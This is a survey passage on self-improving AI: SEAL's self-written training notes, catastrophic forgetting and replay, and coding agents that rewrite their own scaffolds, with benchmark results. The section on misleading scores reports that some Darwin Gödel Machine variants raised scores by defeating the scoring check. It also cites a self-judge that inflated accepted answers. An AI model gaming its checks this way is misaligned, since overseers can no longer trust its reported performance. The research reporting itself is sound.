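Nobody has built a system that starts from random weights, never trains on anything people wrote, and still becomes broadly capable. Such a system would be a clear test of the first explanation. The systems that started without human examples became very good at narrow tasks. The broadly capable ones can have a learning rule as simple as the thermostat's, but they began with writing that took people thousands of years to produce, and then went beyond it in some subjects.

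## SEAL, a language model that retrains itself on new information

A language model can answer questions about a report pasted into a chat, but what it learns in context is gone in the next conversation. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built SEAL in 2025 to try to solve this problem. SEAL is a language model that writes its own training material about a new text, then updates its weights by training on that material.

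### What chat products remembered in late 2026

The leading products mostly handled the problem by keeping notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the memory system that ChatGPT began using in June 2026. A background process reads a user's past conversations and writes notes, which the system supplies as context in later conversations. It also revises old notes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past trip after the date has passed. Kumari's *AI amnesia* (2026) similarly describes product memory in general as stored information that other software adds to the model's prompt.

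Users can read and delete notes like these, but OpenAI warns on a help page that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

Conversations can also change a model's weights more slowly, through later training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has a certain setting turned on. The company decides what goes into that training, and the user's assistant doesn't learn from the conversation immediately.

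Google has published several designs that go further. For example, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a network that updates its core memory while running. But Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, from November 2026, still describes the knowledge in Google's models as frozen at a cutoff date. This may change, since thezvi's *AI #193* lists useful direct editing of language models' weights among GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

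### How SEAL teaches itself a passage

Fine-tuning a model on a passage, which means continuing its training on the new text, does little to get the passage's content into the model's weights. When Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the share of questions it could answer about a passage rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. In SEAL, the model first turns the passage into material that is easier to learn from, which they call a "self-edit". They compare this to a student rewriting a textbook as notes before an exam.

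SEAL has two nested loops. The inner loop changes what the model knows, and the outer loop changes how it writes its notes. Take an invented passage about a lighthouse that opened in 1871 and burned whale oil until 1902, with five questions and their answers. The inner loop has three steps:

1. The model reads the passage and a prompt asking for a list of implications. It might write "The lamp burned whale oil for 31 years" and "The lighthouse opened in the nineteenth century".
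2. A program fine-tunes the model on each line of the list, going through the whole list ten times. To save computing power, it leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of extra weights, an adapter, that modifies their effect.
3. The changed model answers the five questions without seeing the passage. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against the known ones.

The outer loop repeats this to find out which notes work best:

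1. The model writes five different lists about the lighthouse, and the program tries each of them three times. Suppose they lead to 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3 right answers on average.
2. The program keeps the list that scored 3.3 and throws away all the changed copies of the model.
3. After doing the same for 50 passages, it fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the 50 winners. The next round starts with this better note-writer.

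The same model writes the notes and learns from them, so the outer loop changes part of the process SEAL uses to improve itself. The prompt, the fine-tuning procedure and the rule for selecting successful notes stay fixed.

A round requires 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 passes through the inner loop, which took about six hours on two high-end AI chips. Zweiger and colleagues list the amount of computation among SEAL's main limitations. A program that rewards right answers to maths problems only has to compare each answer with the known one, but SEAL has to train and test a whole model for every reward. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate.

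### How much SEAL learned

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop, then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one test they trained a fresh copy of the model on each passage, and in the other they trained a single copy on all 200 together.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
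| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's main result is a rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Nearly half of the gain came from having the model write notes at all, and the other 7.3 points came from the outer loop. The model also learned slightly more from SEAL's notes than from those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger system, but when it trained on one passage at a time, the difference was only about seven questions.

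The outer loop seems to have taught the model mainly to break a passage into many small facts. A person can get a similar effect by changing the prompt. When Zweiger and colleagues asked for a "long list" of implications instead of a list, the score reached 49.3% without the outer loop, above SEAL's 47.0%. The outer loop still raised the score with every prompt they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the best combination reached 55.6%. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, so SEAL shows little sign of improvement in which each gain leads to larger ones.

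Even 55.6% is not very impressive, because the researchers chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its prompt. For a single document, putting the text in the prompt is still the better option.

In a second experiment, SEAL adjusted how it learned. Zweiger and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion weights, simplified puzzles from the first version of the ARC benchmark, which require working out a rule from a few example grids. Here a self-edit was a list of settings in which the model chose whether to add rotated, flipped or resized copies of the examples, how many times to train on them, and how large the learning steps should be. Unlike the thermostat, which could not change its step size η, SEAL chose a new one for each puzzle.

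The settings SEAL chose led to a right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. The test had just 8 held-out puzzles with five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings designed by people, and those settings scored 100%. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to choose settings from a menu, but little evidence of how well this would work on puzzles in general.

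### Why new training erases old knowledge

Zweiger and colleagues also fed SEAL a series of passages, keeping each change to its weights before moving on to the next passage. As the edits accumulated, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines it as losing proficiency at old tasks by learning new ones.

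SEAL did much worse in a longer test. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran its procedure on 100 passages in a row, using a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions. At the end, the model could answer only 1.30% of the questions about the earlier passages, while the original model, with no training on any of the passages, answered 28.17%. Their settings differed from SEAL's, and even training on all 100 passages together gave only 26.52%, so some of the drop may not be due to forgetting. But the model had clearly lost the ability to answer questions it could answer before the procedure began.

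The thermostat shows how this happens. Suppose it has learned that the living room takes 15 minutes per degree, and now it must also heat a bedroom that takes only 5. Its new formula is minutes = (a + b × r) × degrees, where r is 0 for the living room and 1 for the bedroom, and it starts with a = 15 and b = 0. Both weights contribute equally to the error in the bedroom, so each bedroom example lowers them by the same amount, and they end up at a = 10 and b = −5. The bedroom predictions are now right, but if the living room is 3 degrees too cold, the thermostat predicts 30 minutes of heating instead of the correct 45.

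The weights a = 15 and b = −10 would have worked for both rooms, but nothing in the bedroom examples favoured them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of two causes of forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning measures only the error on new material, so it can change the model's answers to everything else.

The other cause is limited capacity. If the thermostat had a single weight for both rooms, that weight could not be correct for both. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may therefore have to lose some old information to learn something new.

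### Rehearsing old knowledge

If the thermostat had kept training on living-room examples alongside the new ones, it would have reached a = 15 and b = −10. Researchers call this replay. The difficulty with language models is that the original training text is often secret or too large to reuse, but a model can generate similar text itself. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the new training and have it write samples. They then minimise

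total error = error on new material + λ × change on old material

where the last term measures how far the model's predictions on the samples have moved from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets how much this matters.

They first taught a tiny model of 2 million weights four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one, but with replay it kept them all. Replay also prevented most of the forgetting when a model with 205 million weights moved from general text to mathematics. In that test, training only a small adapter, as SEAL does, made the model learn less and forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

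The largest model the researchers tested was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They gave it only the marker that opens a text, and it produced samples such as the start of a medical paper and an essay on Cinderella. With these samples, it learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Replay could not make up for a lack of capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models on English and then on Spanish. The one trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, which had 6 million weights and was trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This matters because companies often train small models for a very long time to get models that are cheap to run.

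An average score can also hide forgetting. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026) reports a case where accuracy on four older tasks rose by 0.05 percentage points after new training, but 3.56% of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. The paper therefore also measures how many of the originally right answers stayed right.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 1,024 medical exam questions while replaying four older tasks, using questions and answers that the models had generated. On four other tasks that were not replayed, the model with 0.6 billion weights kept 88.70% of its right answers, the one with 1.7 billion kept 93.28%, and the one with 4 billion kept 96.01%. The models learned almost as much medicine as they did without replay. But when the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed, so that replay replaced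 some medical questions, the gain in medicine fell from 1.17 points to 0.49.

A loss of 4% is small for one update, but a model that learns continually would need many. If it lost 4% of its remaining answers with every update, it would have only 44% of the original answers left after 20 updates. The losses may well slow down, since the least firmly learned answers probably go first, but a single update can't show whether they do.

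### Blocking harmful changes to the weights

Researchers can also use the model's own samples without training on them. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) have a frozen copy of the model write new questions in the style of a few old examples and answer them. They use these questions and answers, along with the old examples, to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows whether raising that weight would make the old answers less likely.

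Suppose the gradient for one weight is 2, and the new training would raise that weight by 0.01. The error on old material would rise by about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the method shrinks the change. If the new training would lower the weight instead, the error on old material would fall, so the method allows the change. The method smooths these decisions over many steps because they can flip from one step to the next. One advantage over replay is that the model never trains on the frozen copy's wrong answers, which can only slow down a change.

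Cho and colleagues tested this on five models with up to 4 billion weights. Using only four or eight old examples, the method prevented 46.6% of the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused in Qwen3-0.6B and 69.4% in Qwen3-4B. Models that learned several tasks in sequence averaged 78.87% accuracy, compared with 69.73% for the best rival method. This is real progress, but nearly a third of the forgetting remained even in the largest model.

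Wang and colleagues instead changed what SEAL's outer loop rewards. Their model chooses which of its 28 layers to update for each passage, and it loses reward if its answers about earlier passages get worse. After 100 passages, it answered 20.46% of the questions about earlier ones, compared with 1.30% for SEAL. But always updating the last ten layers did almost as well, at 20.10%, so the model's own choices added little to retention. Both scores are below the 28.17% that the original model achieved without reading any passages.

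Another option is to give the model more weights for new knowledge. In a method by Behrouz and colleagues, the model alternates between use and a "sleep" phase, in which it activates unused weights, moves recent knowledge into them, and trains on examples it has generated. The method outscored SEAL on SEAL's own tests, with 48.9% against 46.7% for single passages, 46.2% against 43.2% for 200 passages, and 80% against 72.5% on the puzzles. The model also learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other, and forgot little of the first. But a model that keeps adding weights will eventually need either a bigger computer or a way to decide what to drop.

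The 2026 methods nearly solve forgetting for a few updates to a small model with spare capacity. They have not yet made it safe to apply hundreds of updates in a row. The largest models in the replay and gradient experiments had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

### Judging whether new information is true

SEAL's reward depends on questions with known answers that people wrote for every training passage. If a passage gives the wrong date for the lighthouse, the answer key will probably have the same wrong date, and the outer loop will reward the notes that best teach that date. After this training, SEAL can absorb a new passage without any questions, but then nothing checks what it learns. Neither loop compares the passage with other sources or with what the model already knows.

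Models can learn about events that never happened. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model writes news articles and questions about new events, and another trains on them. The researchers invented the events, such as a Brazilian victory in the 2034 football World Cup, so that the answers couldn't already be in the models' training data. After training, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 answered 79.07%. Both were less reliable on exact figures such as wind speeds, for which a database lookup worked better.

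Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while it still has access to the passage. This would remove the need for human questions, but the answers would still come from the passage, and the model might learn to write easy questions. Wang and colleagues tried a reward that uses no questions, based on how much the probability of the new text rises and that of earlier text falls. With this reward, a model that took in 40 long documents piece by piece later answered 42.3% of the questions about them, compared with 38.0% for a model that had each document in its prompt. However, the reward does not depend on whether the text is true, so the model can learn a false rumour as easily as its correction.

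Some evidence suggests that larger models can help decide what is worth keeping. In the experiments by Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, the 4-billion-weight model chose two of the four older tasks to rehearse. When it was told what it would learn next, its choices preserved 95.69% of its right answers on other tasks, against 92.94% for random choices. The smaller models' choices did no better than random ones. However, people had selected the four tasks, and all four were worth keeping.

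A strong language model could probably do much of the work of deciding whether to learn from a passage by checking it against other sources before writing any notes. Training it to do this well would require rewarding it for learning nothing when that is the right decision. Mistakes would also be harder to undo than in a product that keeps notes, where a user can delete a false one. If the model uses a false belief to judge a passage that corrects it, it may reject the correction.

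## Coding agents that edit their own program

Unlike SEAL, which changes a model's weights, some self-modifying agents rewrite only the scaffold, the code around the model. People can read and test this code, and restore the earlier version if an edit fails. EURISKO's attempts to edit its own control loop always produced bugs, but language models' edits make sense far more often because the models can program.

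*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known coding agent that edits its own program. The system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on programming tasks, and it keeps many variants at once, an idea taken from Darwin.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The machine starts with one simple agent, which consists of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools. One tool runs commands in a terminal. The other displays and overwrites files, but only whole files at a time. The machine then repeats this loop 80 times:

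1. **Pick a parent.** The program draws an agent from its archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose the failures.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one feature to add. If it had damaged a long file while rewriting it to change a single line, for example, it might propose a tool that replaces only that line.
3. **Edit the scaffold.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming job and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
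4. **Test the child.** The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates attempt 200 in total.
5. **Keep it.** Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

In a simplified version of the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 50/5 = 10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets a weight of 30, so the program is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

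A child can become a parent, so a better editing tool also helps with later edits to the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues assumed that agents with higher scores on programming tasks would be better at improving themselves, because rewriting their own code is also a programming task. Even so, only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench experiment could still edit code. The agents could not change the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and adding agents to the archive.

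### The results of 2025

SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer models in nearly the same starting scaffold solve 75% or more of a similar set of SWE-bench tasks before any self-editing.

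The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. When a search picks the top scorer among dozens of agents on 50 tasks, part of that agent's score will be due to luck.

The edits behind these gains were practical, and a competent programmer could have suggested any of them. New file tools could show a range of lines and replace a single passage. The best agent on SWE-bench made several attempts at a task and had a model choose between them. Agents also kept a record of what they had tried and why it had failed.

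Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Without the archive, each new agent had to build on the latest working version, so one bad edit could harm every later agent. This version scored only 23.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks. A version that kept the archive but always chose the top scorer reached 39.7% and 30.0%. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so this version would have been unlikely to build on them. In Avida, a harmful mutation similarly preceded EQU.

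Freezing the improver had a smaller effect. When the starting agent made all the edits, instead of its improved descendants, the scores were 39.0% and 28.0%. On SWE-bench, the system therefore gained 19 of the 30 points with a fixed improver.

To check whether the edits suited only one model, the researchers put other models into the finished SWE-bench scaffold without further changes.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Edited scaffold |
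|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

All three improved, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, had no advantage over its predecessor until it got better tools. On Polyglot, the edits barely helped other models. The agent there had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, and its scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but a gain of about one point could easily be chance.

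Transfer between benchmarks was uneven too. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

### Why a rising score can mislead

Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some variants of the system raised a score by defeating the check behind it instead of fixing the problem the score was meant to measure. The developers noticed because the archive records every edit.

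As with EURISKO's heuristic H59, the search rewarded false gains as readily as real ones. The agent should therefore not have access to the code that computes its score.

Protecting the code is not enough by itself, because an agent can fail without tampering with anything. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never managed the target task.

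Chen and colleagues therefore want the final test to use both held-out tasks and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one that guided the search. New essays are little help if the same biased marker grades them. Of 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, they found that 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used for selection.

### Hyperagents, where the improver is editable too

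The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that the skill it tests, programming, is also the skill it needs to edit itself. An agent tested on writing poems would not get better at editing Python as its poems improved. The machine also used a fixed procedure, which people had written for programming tasks, to turn failures into proposed changes to the agent.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined the task-solving part and the improver in a single program and let the improver rewrite all of it, including itself. The researchers kept the archive and started with a very simple agent that answered each task with one call to a frozen model. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. For the more interesting tests, outside programming, they ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported the median.

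One task was to read a machine-learning paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The starting agent scored 0.0 on held-out papers only because its answers weren't in the required format, so part of the later rise to 0.710 came from learning that format.

The notes that one hyperagent stored in its memory allow a rough correction. They describe a version that correctly identified 38% of the accepted papers and 88% of the rejected ones, for an overall accuracy of 63%. These figures imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would score about 50%. If the held-out papers were similarly balanced, judgement improved from roughly 50% accuracy to 71%. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 63%.

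The other task was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns by trial and error. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a formula that simply rewarded height. The hyperagents nearly always found reward functions that made the robot jump, although a robot can also score reasonably well by standing tall.

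Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine after rewriting its fixed instructions by hand for each task. It scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots, and neither difference from the hyperagents was statistically significant. The editable improver saved people the work of adapting the system by hand, but it did not clearly produce better results.

### Does a learned improver help with a new subject?

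The improvers had added useful routines to their own code. One kept a table of scores and calculated whether recent versions were getting better. Another wrote notes on its experiments. It once recorded that generation 55 was too harsh on papers, generation 64 was more balanced, and a later change had made the agent so lenient that it accepted 94% of them.

These habits might help with other subjects, so the researchers moved the evolved agents to a task they had never seen, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They held the improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it improved the grading agent. They moved the two parts separately to see which one mattered.

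| What they carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| The task-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| The improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that a system can learn to improve things. The improver was developed on tasks involving papers and robots, and it also worked on mathematics without the rest of the agent. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so an improver that reliably fixes the format gets a large part of the gain at once. The wide interval in the second row fits this explanation, since it suggests that some runs fixed the format and others didn't.

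A longer run supports the same conclusion. When the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents with the transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and agents that started from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that chance could easily explain. Practice on other subjects gave the system a head start but probably didn't raise the level it could eventually reach.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that the set of tasks, the model's weights, the way of evaluating agents and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. They write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

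### A high scorer can have poor descendants

Both systems give agents with higher scores more chances to produce children. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents have better descendants. Across the agents in a finished search, they measured the correlation between the score that had guided each agent's selection and the best result among its descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean the score predicts the descendants' success perfectly, and 0 would mean it doesn't help predict it.

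For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. This weakens the assumption that a better programmer is a better self-improver. An edit may raise the agent's score but make its code harder to improve later. A score based on a few tasks is also noisy, which would lower the correlation even if the assumption were true.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the share of attempted tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its three children pass 4, 5 and 4 of 10 each. Its clade has passed 19 of 40, or 47.5%. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6, 7 and 7, so its clade has passed 24 of 40, or 60%. The program would be more likely to choose B as the next parent, though it chooses partly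 at random so that it also tries agents with few test results.

The clade score correlated with descendants' success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. To avoid a circular comparison, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant. Both correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the clade score's lead was much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.512 against 0.406, but larger on Polyglot.

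The search found good agents faster with the new rule. It used 517 hours of processor time for 800 task evaluations on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), and the older system's best agent solved 32 (53.3%). University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that also scores agents by their descendants.

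In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks people have checked are solvable, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On a related benchmark, with every overlapping task removed, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. So most of the improvement carried over to tasks not used in the search.

### Does improving the improver pay?

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, September 2026) tests this with much stronger models and removes benchmark scores from the search. An agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the commands that failed and the output it couldn't read, and then revises its own tools and instructions. The revised agent does the next round of editing. Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations and read each other's records, and the researchers test only the last agent in each line.

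For comparison, Yang and colleagues had the starting agent do all the editing. It worked on the latest version of the code each time, so changes accumulated but didn't affect how it edited. The table lists their results beside the equivalent comparisons from the other systems.

| Experiment | Start | Fixed improver | Evolving improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
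| Darwin Gödel Machine, 50 Polyglot tasks | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Hyperagents, robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

The evolving improver did best in every row, but the SelfSearch differences are tiny. Each test had 120 tasks, and each percentage for a finished search is the average of two agents. With GPT-5.6, the two agents from the evolving search solved 93 and 90 tasks, a total of 183 out of 240, while those from the fixed search solved 88 and 91, a total of 179.

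If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) would be about

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 240) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points, and the measured difference is 1.7. With DeepSeek V4, the difference is 2.9 points and the standard error about 3.3. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which probably reduces the noise somewhat. But for a difference of 1.7 points to reach two standard errors, each version would need about 5,400 attempts instead of 240.

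Yang and colleagues ran only one search for each combination of model and method, a bigger problem that more tasks would not solve. A second search might produce different tools. Even two agents from the same GPT-5.6 search solved 55.1% and 44.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They had received different instructions about what to improve, but the gap is six times the apparent benefit of an evolving improver. Yang and colleagues call for independent repeat searches.

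The earlier experiments had larger effects, and Hyperagents had five runs per method. But when an improver evolves, it changes together with the agent it works on. Even if the final agent is better than one produced by a fixed improver, that doesn't prove that the late improver is better than the early one, however many times the experiment is repeated. Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, which gives both improvers the same starting agent and the same budget and compares what they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four made such a comparison. The mathematics-grading experiment comes close to a swap test, so it is stronger evidence than most of the results in the table.

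Improving the improver probably helps when the first improver is poor. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, and the first hyperagent improver achieved almost nothing in mathematics grading. A strong model can already edit code well with crude tools, which leaves less to gain. No experiment showed gains growing from one round to the next, which the strongest form of recursive self-improvement would require.

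### ELITE, which chooses edits without running tasks

Testing every new agent is slow and expensive. SelfSearch avoids it by learning from editing sessions. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, avoid it by having the model compare finished pieces of code. Their system, ELITE, came out in November 2026 and works as follows:

1. The agent reads its own source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a particular limitation.
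2. It implements each one separately on a fresh copy of itself, so that seven different children share one parent.
3. Simple automatic checks remove any child that doesn't run or lacks a required part.
4. The model reads the surviving versions and decides which changes complement each other, which overlap and which conflict. It then writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones.
5. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a stricter set of checks. Otherwise, the parent stays.

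In one round, one child agent had learned to read the full output of a command, and another had learned to report whether the command had failed. The combined agent did both, whereas a search that selects whole agents would have had to choose between the two children.

With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, ELITE raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but both had used those same 60 tasks to choose their agents. ELITE took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 16 hours and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

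The ranking changed on benchmarks that none of the systems had used. ELITE's agent gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. The other two agents' scores changed by at most 1.3 points on either, which suggests that many of their edits suited only the 60 tasks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE's agent again transferred best, but by smaller margins. Overfitting isn't the full explanation, because ELITE gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without receiving any results from those tasks.

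In an early round, six of the first seven children, each with a separately written change, scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0%. Six unrelated problems are unlikely to have all been that large, so the starting scaffold may have had one serious weakness on these tasks that almost any careful revision repaired.

The seventh child passed the automatic checks but solved only 3.3% of the tasks, so the checks are evidently a poor measure of ability. They are still essential, because without them the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Because ELITE never measures ability, it can't detect when an accepted change makes the agent worse, which happened twice in the one run the researchers examined in detail.

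### How much comes from the model and how much from the edits?

Some headline gains combine the effects of the agents' edits and a stronger model. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents share their code changes and logs, and report a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. After 20 of the 30 rounds, however, they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a matching switch reached 56.7%. Sharing may well explain the other 14.3 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the first 36.7 came from the edits and how much from the new model.

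The experiments that kept the same model throughout are easier to interpret. The next table shows their results on subsets of SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the share of the starting agent's failures that the edits removed, because an agent that already solves 80% of the tasks can gain at most 20 percentage points.

| Model solving the tasks | System | Before edits | After edits | Failures removed |
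|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | ELITE | 48.0% | 56.7% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ELITE | 64.0% | 73.3% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ELITE | 70.0% | 78.0% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SelfSearch | 75.0% | 76.2% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | SelfSearch | 81.7% | 86.7% | 27% |

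Self-editing typically removed about a quarter of the failures. The first two rows overstate the gains, because those systems chose their agents on the same tasks used to score them. But the gains have persisted with stronger models. In the Claude Opus 5.5 experiment, the edits improved even mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed scaffold.

Changing the model made a bigger difference. The other six rows start from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first scaffold or one much like it. Without any self-edits, that design solved 20% of the tasks with a 2024 model and 48% to 82% with 2026 models, a 35% to 77% reduction in failures. The comparison is rough because the tasks and settings differed. Even with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the SelfSearch and ELITE rows start almost 18 points apart. Newer models may also have seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training.

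The contributions of the model and the scaffold edits can't be separated exactly, because the effect of the edits depends on the model. The same edits raised o3-mini's score by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 40.5. A scaffold can prevent a model from using abilities it already has, and a good edit removes that obstacle.

The edits also come from the model. In SelfSearch, the GPT agents gave themselves tools to view a range of lines and replace an exact passage of text, as the Darwin Gödel Machine had done. Yang and colleagues note that these tools resemble designs people had already shown to be effective for coding agents. The model's training data probably included descriptions of such tools, so the agents may have recalled a good part of their improvements instead of inventing them.

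Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent that keeps revising its own work gets diminishing returns as long as the set of changes it can reach stays the same. In their account, retraining the model can raise the limit on the agent's performance, more attempts in the same setup only approach that limit faster, and scaffold edits fall between the two. They propose an experiment to test these claims but haven't run it, and the diminishing returns they report from a coding benchmark could arise partly because the hardest tasks are left until last.

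The results so far fit their argument fairly well. A better scaffold gives a frozen model better tools, more attempts and a memory of its mistakes, which can help a lot if the first scaffold was crude. But the model supplies the programming knowledge, diagnoses each failure and writes each edit. Most of the ability therefore lies in the frozen model, which none of these agents has yet improved.

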